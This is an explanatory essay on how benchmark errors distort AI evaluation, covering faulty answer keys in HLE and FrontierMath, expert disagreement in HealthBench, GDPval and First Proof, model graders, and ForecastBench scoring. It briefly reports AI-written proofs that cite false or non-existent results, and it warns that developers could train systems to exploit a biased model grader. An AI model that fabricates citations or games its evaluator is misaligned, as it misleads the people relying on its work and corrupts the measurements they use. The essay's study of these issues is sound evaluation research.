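Here *e* is the share of questions in the finished test with a wrong answer key, *a* is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and *g* is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that can answer every question correctly and had no access to the answer key will have *a* equal to 1 and *g* close to 0, so it will score about 1 − *e*.

For HLE, an error rate of 15% puts this ceiling at about 85%. For the first version of FrontierMath, the ceiling was about 58%, if models lost the mark on every problem with an error. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 of the uncorrected test. About 43% of the problems in those tiers had errors, so the model may have solved as many as 88% of the sound ones (50 divided by 57).

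That is an upper limit, because a misprint does not always stop a model from working out what the author meant, and GPT-5.4 Pro may have gained some of its marks on faulty problems. The true figure is between 50% and 87%, which is too wide a range to tell how good the model was at this kind of mathematics.

Wrong answer keys distort rankings less than scores. If no model matches a wrong key, all models score zero on those questions, so their order stays the same, although the gaps between them shrink. The order can change when one model matches wrong keys more often than another. Suppose a fifth of the keys are wrong. Model A solves 80% of the questions with correct keys and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 64%. Model B solves 78% of the questions with correct keys but matches 15% of the wrong keys, so it scores 65.4% and ranks higher.

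A model might match a wrong answer key because it learned from the same mistaken source as the question's author, or because the key was in its training data. The second possibility matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the test and has the solutions to most of its problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the part of Tiers 1–3 to which OpenAI has full access and 42% on the part that Epoch AI holds back, but in Tier 4 it did better on the held-back part. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

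Faults that affect only some models can also distort rankings. All five results that improved after the regraded Tier 4 problem was corrected were from OpenAI models. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection failures affected 8 of the 48 problems, and it generally marked those as wrong. It also marked 3 of the 48 as wrong for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, after at least ten failed retries of each.

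The large corrections have mostly left the models' rankings unchanged. Epoch found similar rankings on the two versions of FrontierMath. Zhai and colleagues compared seven models on the full text-only version of HLE, and the corrections changed their order only by breaking a tie. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. But on the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Errors are therefore more likely to affect a ranking based on a small part of a test, such as its biology questions, than one based on the whole test.

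Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. Each model gives a confidence score with each HLE answer, and the calibration error measures how far those scores depart from the model's accuracy. When the test came out, Phan and colleagues reported calibration errors above 70% for every model and took them as a sign of hallucination. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions was 63% before the corrections and 28% after. Presumably, many of its confident answers had been correct but marked wrong.

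### How auditors find wrong keys

The most reliable and most expensive way to check an answer is to have new experts solve the question without seeing the answer key. At the $400 per question estimated earlier for two independent solutions, rechecking all of HLE would cost about $1 million, so auditors use cheaper signals to decide which questions the experts should review.

The most useful of these is agreement among models. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, then either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake, unless they agreed by chance. That may well happen on a multiple-choice question, but hardly ever on an exact-answer one. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained a misprint that Epoch corrected only in January 2026. Several models had been giving the same twelve-digit answer, 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as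 printed.

Auditors can also find suspect answer keys by comparing how different models do on the same question. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so the key is worth rechecking if the best models miss a question that several weak ones get right. This check doesn't work on questions that every model fails, which are the kind that adversarial filtering produces.

Models' confidence is a weaker sign of a faulty question. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points. A rise would be expected if the models had detected something odd in the original wording, but this one is too small to identify individual bad questions.

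Literature searches work best for factual questions, where a published paper can contradict the key. They are less useful for a new calculation, which nobody will have published. They can also mislead, as they did with an HLE question about how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable once opened in a sterile environment. The key gave one hour as the answer. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as requiring immediate use, with the one-hour limit applying only to vials, and an outside expert agreed. FutureHouse suspected that the confusion came from a presentation slide on a Californian regulator's website. AI research tools often found the same slide and gave the same answer as the key.

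### Does auditing with models bend the key?

An objection to these methods is that they use models to correct the tests that measure models. If auditors look mainly at questions where models' answers differ from the key, their corrections will tend to move the key towards the models' answers.

Part of this objection is right. Suppose 100 answer keys are wrong and models happen to agree with 10 of them. An audit of the disagreements can fix at most 90, so models will still earn marks for wrong answers on the other 10, as they would on the ampoule question. The errors left after such an audit will mostly favour the models.

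A second, more serious worry is that auditors will replace correct answers with popular ones. Zhai and colleagues give a possible example. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller "draft" model propose text that the main model accepts or rejects. It asked what share of the proposals the main model should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original key said slightly less than all of them, because computer chips do the arithmetic a little differently in the two roles. The auditors changed this to exactly all, since the difference comes from the hardware and not the method. An engineer could defend either answer, but the new one is the textbook answer and probably also the one most models would give.

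The scores in the same paper may be a sign that the auditors shifted more answers towards whatever models commonly say. The seven models scored between 43% and 52% on the revised questions, and between about 24% and 48% on the unrevised text-only questions, assuming the revised ones make up 26% of the set. Grok 4.1 was the weakest on both, at 43% and about 24%. Shifting the answers would have helped weaker models on the revised questions in this way.

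However, adversarial filtering would produce the same result. An easy question could get into HLE only if its answer key was wrong or the models were unlucky. Once somebody corrects the key, a weak model can answer the question. The scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

There is also some evidence that the audit was not biased. Outside specialists screened the HLE questions themselves, including ones that models had not disputed. The audit also did not noticeably favour the company's own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points on the full set while the other six models gained between 7.8 and 11.5.

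Models are still poor judges of whether a question makes sense. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports on SOOHAK, a test that includes 99 mathematics problems with contradictions or missing assumptions. A model gets credit on these only if it points out the flaw. No model did so on half of them, and the Qwen3 models did so on less than 3%. More computing time made models better at solving problems but not at recognising those with no answer. Later models may do better, and a model told to look for errors may find more flaws than a model trying to solve the problem. But an auditor who relies on models will miss many badly posed questions, and will sometimes get a confident "correction" to a question that has no right answer.

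The risk that reviewers will simply defer to the AI is smallest in mathematics, where an expert can check a single alleged error without redoing the whole problem. Epoch's human review also ended with more faulty problems than the AI-assisted review had flagged by May, which suggests that the reviewers did more than approve a list, although the AI-assisted review was still going on and may have flagged more later. In medicine or biology, checking an alleged error often means deciding which source to trust, and the model and the expert may both rely on the same bad one.

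Auditors could measure the problem directly at modest cost. They could show experts the key's answer and the models' answer without saying which is which, and ask which is right. They could also have experts recheck a random sample of the questions on which the models and the key agree. The error rate in that sample, say 2%, would estimate how often the key is wrong on questions that an audit of disagreements doesn't check.

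A more drastic solution is to do without an answer key. Epoch AI has announced a set of 68 problems that require a model to write its proof in Lean, a formal language. The weak point is still the translation of each problem into Lean. Fifty of the translations came from an existing Google project, and Epoch had an AI model write the other 18. These have passed a first review, but Epoch's staff say they are not Lean experts and there may be errors.

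## How is work graded when experts disagree?

Correcting an answer key makes sense only if the question has one correct answer, and many professional questions do not. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a two-year-old who has a fever but is drinking and playing normally, and the chatbot suggests watching the child at home overnight. A family doctor passes the answer and a paediatrician fails it. The paediatrician may have overlooked a sentence listing the symptoms that need urgent care, in which case the label is a mistake and rereading the answer will resolve the disagreement. Or the paediatrician may have read every word and still think that a child so young should see a doctor the same day. The two doctors then differ over how much risk to accept, and rechecking will not show that either is wrong.

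Experts often disagree, even on work they do every day. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance. Concordance was 48% for borderline cases of atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two graders label the same way. In this invented example, two physicians grade the same 100 chatbot answers.

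| | Physician B passes | Physician B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Physician A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 70 passes and 10 fails out of 100 answers, so their percentage agreement is 80%. But both pass most answers, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. If each passed a random 80% of the answers, they would both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and so agree on 68%.

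Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders get beyond that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the physicians had each passed half the answers and still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. The same percentage agreement can therefore reflect quite different levels of agreement beyond chance. A grader who passed every answer would also agree with Physician A 80% of the time, but with a kappa of zero.

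Agreement between clinicians can be low in ordinary medical practice. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement on diagnoses of major depression had a kappa of 0.28, although the manual gives structured criteria.

### HealthBench: physicians write the criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses rubrics to break one large judgement into many small ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

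A response's score is its total points, after deductions, divided by the maximum possible. Suppose someone asks about a swollen calf after a long flight, and the rubric gives 8 points for advising a same-day check for a blood clot, 5 for asking about breathlessness, 4 for explaining the risk and 3 for plain language. It deducts 6 for recommending massage, which could dislodge a clot. A response that advises the check, explains the risk in plain language and recommends massage gets 9 out of 20, or 45%. A response that omits the check but does everything else right gets 12 out of 20, or 60%.

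Many clinicians would rank those two responses the other way round. Compensatory scoring causes this problem because it lets an answer's strengths in one area offset a serious failing in another. *ClinConsensus* instead sets a threshold that an answer has to meet across its criteria.

Physicians could not mark every response from every model against 48,562 criteria, so OpenAI used its own model GPT-4.1 as the grader. To check its grading, 186 of the physicians made 60,896 judgements on whether responses met 34 of the criteria. OpenAI reported a macro F1 score, which averages how well two graders match on passes and on fails, so that the many easy passes do not dominate the score. The two physicians in the table above have a macro F1 of 0.69 even though they agree on 80% of the answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the real physicians and agreed with them about as often as they agreed with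 one another, 55% to 75% of the time in both cases.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed. The physicians passed 77% of responses overall, so their kappa was probably a little under 0.4, close to that of the invented pair.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain very little of this disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the individual case and includes both slips and considered judgements. Nobody can separate the two in this data, because each physician graded a given case only once. If some of them regraded the same responses a month later, the results would give an estimate of the slips.

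Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that benchmark makers can act on. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation left out relevant context or had ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details should therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, since this factor explains only about 3% of the variation. The highest disagreement rate, 30%, was on criteria about whether the model should ask for more information. Adding the details could spoil questions meant to test this, because the model would no longer need to ask.

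OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own queries. According to *MDIA* (2026), its 525 cases were selected from 15,079 conversations, and the best published baseline score in May 2026 was 0.590, for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case. The scores are also adjusted for length because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, response length can influence automated grading.

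A good rubric does not help if the test software leaves out part of the question. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician sends a follow-up message that refines the question. *MDIA* reports that OpenAI's reference code passed only the last message to the model, so the model never saw some of the context that the rubric covered. *MDIA* presents a competing medical system, so its criticism of the standard set-up may be biased, but anyone can check this claim against the code.

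### When one analyst's opinion becomes the rubric

A rubric can also make a matter of opinion look like a fact. In 2026 a former hedge fund analyst who writes on Substack as theagenticanalyst read all 220 questions in FrontierFinance, Samaya's financial research benchmark, and judged 163 of their rubrics (74%) to be flawed. That figure is one person's judgement, and the analyst reports being a competitor of Samaya.

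Some of the alleged faults are plain mistakes. One question asked for the brewer Molson Coors's sales volumes, but 52 of the 53 essential data criteria were about net sales. Others penalise legitimate differences of judgement. The rubric for a question about Norwegian Cruise Line had 199 criteria, and 191 of them reproduced one person's model of the company's debt, including its arbitrary assumptions. An analyst who built a different but defensible model would fail nearly all of them.

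The writer tested the audit by mixing 73 of the rubrics judged faulty with 20 judged sound and giving them, unlabelled, to two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both models found a problem in 67 of the 73, but also in 5 of the 20. This is decent evidence that the writer did not choose rubrics arbitrarily, though a model asked to look for defects tends to find some.

The models agreed much less about which defects would make a correct answer fail. GPT classed 54 of the 73 this way and Claude classed 29, with 26 in common. They gave the same verdict on 42 of the 73 (58%), and the formula above gives a kappa of 0.23. When the writer reran 20 cases unchanged, Claude repeated its decision on 19 and GPT on 11, so some of the disagreement must come from GPT's inconsistency.

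FrontierFinance uses three AI judges that vote on each of its 11,543 criteria. Samaya's own system led the published ranking by 1.6 points, with each system run once. Even if the audit overstates the number of bad rubrics, that lead is too small to mean much.

### GDPval: comparing finished work

In OpenAI's GDPval, graders compare pieces of work instead of checking each against a list of criteria. A professional reads a request and ranks two or more finished pieces of work without being told who or what made them. This allows for several good ways of doing a job, because graders can recognise the better report without first agreeing on everything a good report contains.

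*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in the occupation, with an average of 14, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. An average task takes a professional seven hours, and the result may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Other professionals from the same occupations graded the work on a subset of 220 tasks.

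Professional graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and OpenAI's experimental model grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. If every comparison had to have a winner and each side won half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 between two professionals and 0.32 between a professional and the model. Graders could also declare a tie, so the true values are somewhat different. OpenAI released the model grader for convenience and still recommends human graders.

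The comparisons were not completely blind. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so a grader with a favourite model could have recognised that model's work. Graders also differed in how much weight they gave to appearance and accuracy, which partly decided which model won. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy.

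Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest overall result. These results are from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, because several newer generations have appeared since.

Repeating the exercise for a new model is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at each task and had three people grade each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, averaging over an hour each. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for HLE, grading one model would cost about $200,000, unless graders saved time by ranking several models' work together.

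### First Proof: thirty mathematicians and 39 proofs

Mathematicians can also disagree when grading proofs, even though a proof is either valid or not. A written proof can have a gap that any specialist could fill in a minute or one that would take a week, and graders have to decide which gaps matter.

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. For its second batch, in June 2026, four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 proofs, one fewer than expected because of a server error. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three specialists reviewed each proof, without knowing which system had written it, and recommended one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or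 reject. An editorial board then gave the final verdict. The two highest grades counted as a pass.

Some graders were unsure how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to count revisions as minor if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error that they would not need to see the correction. The organisers also said that a correct and comprehensible proof should pass, however bad its writing or citations.

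This settled many cases but not all. The graders debated whether one proof about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure, needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The proof, written by an AI system called ProofCouncil, relied on the false claim that a key step was already in the literature. The graders thought the step was probably true and spent a long time working out how someone might prove it. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave ProofCouncil's total as "six or seven" out of 10 and attributed the uncertainty to answers close to the pass mark. ProofCouncil has six passes in the published verdicts, and the server error left it with no answer to a seventh problem that the organisers thought it would probably have solved.

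Running all four systems cost $9,116, or about $234 per proof. First Proof has not said how much it paid the graders. If each of the thirty graders worked two eight-hour days, grading took 480 hours, or about 12 hours per proof. If their time was worth more than $19 an hour, grading cost more than producing the proofs. At $100 an hour, grading would have cost $48,000, or about $1,230 per proof, roughly a hundred times the $12 or so it cost to produce each proof with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

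The graders needed detailed knowledge of the field. In one submission, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. In another, it cited a real result but claimed that a property held everywhere, when it is proved only "almost everywhere". The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues thought that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI-written solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

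The third batch, in October 2026, changed the scoring to discourage systems from submitting bad proofs. Graders scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a dispute about the writing no longer affected the verdict on the mathematics. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, with zero for declining to answer, and a proof needed a mean of at least 0.5 to count as correct. Siege, an Anthropic system, declined five of the ten problems and solved three of the others, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

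ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. First Proof (2026) reports that Astra's whole run cost $36, compared with $117 for its predecessor in June, and that grading took thirty experts two days, as it had before. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

### Can a model do the grading?

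The prices make model graders attractive, but a study of mathematics problems with short answers shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician edited 647 of them and set aside 247 that a grader could not fairly mark against a short answer, for example because they asked for a proof or referred to a missing diagram. This left 4,181 clean problems in the new version, Omni-MATH-2.

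Five leading models answered these, and two other models graded the answers: Omni-Judge, a small model that the original makers had trained for grading, and GPT-5 mini, a newer general model from OpenAI. The graders disagreed 338 times on GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and excluded 14 because the problem or the reference answer was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining audited cases.

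That percentage applies only to disagreements. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's answers, or nearly 7% of the clean problems. Most of its errors came from treating equal expressions as different. In one case, the reference answer was a sum written out term by term in symbols, and GPT-5 had simplified it to n(n+1)/3, rounded up. Omni-Judge marked this wrong because the two "differ in their mathematical structures".

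The errors did not affect all models equally. GPT-5's overall score was nearly the same under both graders, so the mistakes in its favour must have roughly cancelled out those against it. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did. Gemini moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the marking.

GPT-5 mini made mistakes too. For 28 problems with missing diagrams, GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information, and GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong. GPT-5 mini had also been instructed to trust the reference answer, and it did so even when that answer was incomplete. The audit did not cover problems on which both graders made the same mistake. For at least some of the difficult cases, the mathematicians had help from language models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the models under test.

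There is still a strong case for using models as graders. The alternative is usually a tired human expert or no grading at all, and experts agree with one another only moderately well. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would have. In a separate medical study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, a panel of language models scored slightly higher on agreement than clinicians did with one another (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). A model can also mark every answer from every system in an afternoon, so researchers can repeat runs and report error bars. Omni-Judge's failings mostly disappeared when a better model replaced it, and Ballon and colleagues needed experts for only 100 cases to find this out.

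The main argument against relying on model graders is that errors by many human graders tend to cancel out, while a single model's errors repeat. If one physician in ten dislikes long answers, the effect on a benchmark's average is small. If the model grader overrates long answers, every long-winded system gains, and developers can train their systems to exploit this. Matching the average physician does not rule out such a bias, because a grader can do well on the many easy cases and still be biased towards one style in the close ones, which separate the leading models. Another concern is that OpenAI wrote HealthBench, supplied its grader and competes on it. There was no sign of favouritism in the Omni-MATH-2 study, where switching to an OpenAI grader helped Google's model.

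The objection is strongest for long proofs. ProofCouncil used several models to check its own work, and graders still found false citations in its proof about matroids. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned some of the First Proof referee reports into a test for automatic graders, with 16 proofs, 3 of them correct. A grader that rejected every proof would agree with the experts on 13 of the 16, or 81%, but its kappa would be zero. Showing whether a model can do this job will take a much larger set of expert-graded proofs.

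A reasonable compromise is to have experts write the criteria and a model apply them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, reports that model graders were about 27% more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. Experts would still need to regrade a random sample of each system's answers to detect whether the grader favours one system.

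### What to do with disputed items

Majority voting works well against slips. If three graders each have an 80% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right 90% of the time. But if an error is so subtle that each grader has only a 40% chance of spotting it, the majority will spot it just 35% of the time, less often than a single grader would. A vote also cannot settle a real difference of judgement. If two doctors would send the feverish child to a clinic and one would not, the vote shows only which view was more common among the three doctors the benchmark maker happened to recruit. HealthBench had a median of two physicians per case, so in many cases a disagreement could leave no majority.

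In adjudication, someone who has read the arguments on both sides makes the decision, as First Proof's editors did. This suits disputes about facts, because one grader may have noticed something the others missed and can point to it. But when the dispute is about values, adjudication replaces several opinions with one, and the final label doesn't show that anyone disagreed. First Proof reduced this problem by publishing the referee reports with the verdicts.

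Model graders can go through a similar process. For the mathematics system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), three models scored each proof from 0 to 7. If their scores were too far apart, they saw one another's assessments and graded the proof again, and the lowest new score counted. Using the lowest score reduces the chance of accepting a bad proof, but it also means rejecting some good ones.

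Benchmark makers can also score an answer by the share of experts who accept it. If seven out of ten physicians would accept an answer, it gets 0.7 instead of a pass. This is the most honest way to handle a real difference of judgement, and it prevents a model from getting no credit for an answer that only a reputable minority accepts. But it takes many experts. With ten physicians, the margin of error on that 0.7 is nearly 0.3 either way, and with two the only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. It is also the wrong method for factual questions, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many mathematicians accept it. *RMA* (2026) had at least three experts judge each proof for problems from First Proof's first batch. It called a proof correct or incorrect only if they were unanimous, and otherwise reported it as "inconclusive".

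Dropping disputed items is the easiest remedy and the most damaging. Suppose a model grader matches the experts on 95% of undisputed cases and matches any given expert half the time on disputed ones. If 22.5% of cases are disputed, as in HealthBench, its overall agreement is about 85%. Deleting the disputed cases would raise that figure to 95% without improving the grader. It would also change what the test measures. Physicians mostly agreed on responses that were clearly good or clearly bad and split on borderline ones, partly because the same votes were used to measure quality. Without its disputed cases, HealthBench would have fewer borderline responses and fewer situations in which the model has to decide whether to ask for more information, a decision that is a large part of a doctor's work.

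## How can forecasting be tested before the answers exist?

In a forecasting test, a model predicts events that haven't happened yet, so it can't have seen the answers in training. The events later supply the answers, so testers don't need an expert to write them. Hardly anyone disputes last month's inflation rate, whereas doctors may never agree on whether a chatbot should have sent a feverish child to a clinic.

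Testers who use questions about future events have to wait for the answers, and they have to write questions that somebody can rule on. Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform were asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, with at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September 2025. That wording specifies the threshold, the dates and whose casualties count, whereas people could disagree about the answer to "Will relations between India and Pakistan get worse this summer?" The ruling still depends on somebody's casualty figures.

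Rulings can also be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly issued mistaken or controversial ones. An earlier project of Paleka's used a search tool to settle questions automatically and had an error rate of 1–5%. That is far below the error rates in HLE or FrontierMath, but it still penalises justified confidence. If 3% of rulings are wrong, a forecaster who is rightly certain of an outcome will score best on average by giving it a probability of 97%.

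### A round of ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In its original design, an automated system updates a bank of several thousand questions every night (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

About half the questions in each round are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND platform, where people bet on events or post forecasts. The system gives priority to heavily traded questions because they tend to be better written. A model gives one probability for each market question.

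The rest are dataset questions. The system generates them by filling in templates with figures from five sources: a database of armed conflict and protest, two collections of economic statistics, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. One question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the previous year. A model forecasts each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

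The first version of ForecastBench had 1,000 questions per round, half of which combined two other questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the version that replaced it in October 2025, which has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions every two weeks. The timetable below comes mainly from *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds).

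| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −10 | The system draws the questions and records the current market prices |
| 0, at 00:00 UTC | FRI publishes the questions |
| 0, at 23:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
| 1 | FRI publishes everyone's forecasts |
| About 10 to 14 | The first dataset questions resolve |
| 50 | A new system can enter the main ranking |

The 24-hour window makes it impractical for a team to answer the questions by hand. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set the 50-day wait because it found that earlier scores were unreliable. According to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a preliminary leaderboard ranks systems sooner, once 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, but it excludes market questions.

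Many market questions are still open after 50 days. Under the original rules, FRI scores these provisionally against the previous day's market price. If the price implies 20% and a model forecasts 90%, the model's provisional score is (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49, where lower is better. If the event happens, the score improves to 0.01. Until the question resolves, a model that is right to disagree with the market scores worse than one that matches it.

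FRI publishes two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models without tools, extra training or market prices. On the tournament leaderboard, developers may use any method, including search or combining several models, and the prompts include the market price from ten days earlier.

The human baseline is the expensive part. FRI collected forecasts on a 200-question subset from the public and from superforecasters, who are selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts. It last surveyed superforecasters in 2024 and planned another survey for autumn 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, an average of about eight superforecasters answered each question. If each answer took 15 minutes, the survey needed 400 hours of work, or $40,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. Repeating it for all 26 rounds in a year would cost over $1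 million.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, says its basic projects use 16 or more people per question and let them work in teams and update their forecasts. It has an interest in making the human baseline look weak, but these conditions do differ from those of the 2024 survey, in which superforecasters worked alone on a long list of questions. The survey therefore probably didn't measure the best they can do.

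### The Brier score

A Brier score averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, and lower is better. Here is an invented forecaster's score on three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will the rail strike last beyond Friday? | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| Will the housing bill pass by June? | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 |

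The total is 0.46, so the Brier score is 0.46 / 3, or about 0.153. The last forecast, the only one on the wrong side of 50%, accounts for more than three-quarters of the total.

The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

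The first term on the right disappears when f equals p, so any exaggeration worsens the expected score. No forecaster can avoid the second term. Someone who knows that an event has exactly a 70% chance still expects a score of 0.21.

That unavoidable part of the score is largest for events near 50% and small for rare ones, so the average can reward progress on near-50% questions more than foresight about rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin-flips scores 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin-flips scores about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

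Calibration, another common measure, is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Unhelpful forecasts can still score well on it. In Paleka and colleagues' example, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the winner. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest is more useful but worse calibrated. The second forecast does get the better Brier score, which is the lower one, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

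### The Brier Index

Few readers can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. In March 2026 FRI therefore switched its leaderboard to a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The formula gives the stated values. Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, so their index is 50%. A forecaster who is always certain and right gets 100%, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 0%. The forecaster in the table gets 1 − √0.153, or about 61%.

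The index differs from the share of questions the forecaster got right. A forecaster who gives a 51% chance to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time, but has an index of only 51%.

FRI first said that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim after two readers pointed out the error. With a single question, the index depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58%, while a forecast of 100% has one of 70%. The incentive to exaggerate nearly vanishes with ten independent questions, and a ForecastBench round has hundreds. The conversion to the index doesn't change rankings, since FRI averages the Brier scores before converting them.

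### When forecasters answer different questions

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and current models answer different ones. If the 2024 questions were easier, raw scores would make the superforecasters look too strong compared with the models. FRI therefore estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores accordingly.

For dataset questions, FRI uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of two parts, one for the forecaster and one for the question. If an older model answered two rounds, its Brier score was 0.05 worse in the second, and nothing else changed, then the second round was 0.05 harder. FRI can adjust for that when scoring a new forecaster who answered only the second round. The estimate becomes less reliable as the chain of shared questions gets longer. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 had no questions in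 common with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depended entirely on other models that linked them through shared questions.

The tournament leaderboard uses the market's error to measure how difficult a market question is. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.20 on questions where the market price scored 0.25, and forecaster B scores 0.08 on questions where the price scored 0.05. B has the better (lower) raw score, but A ranks higher because A beat the market by 0.05 and B lost to it by 0.03.

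Dominus (2026) works through the superforecasters' result in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of FRI's public code and data. On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. FRI then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596, or an index of about 75.6%.

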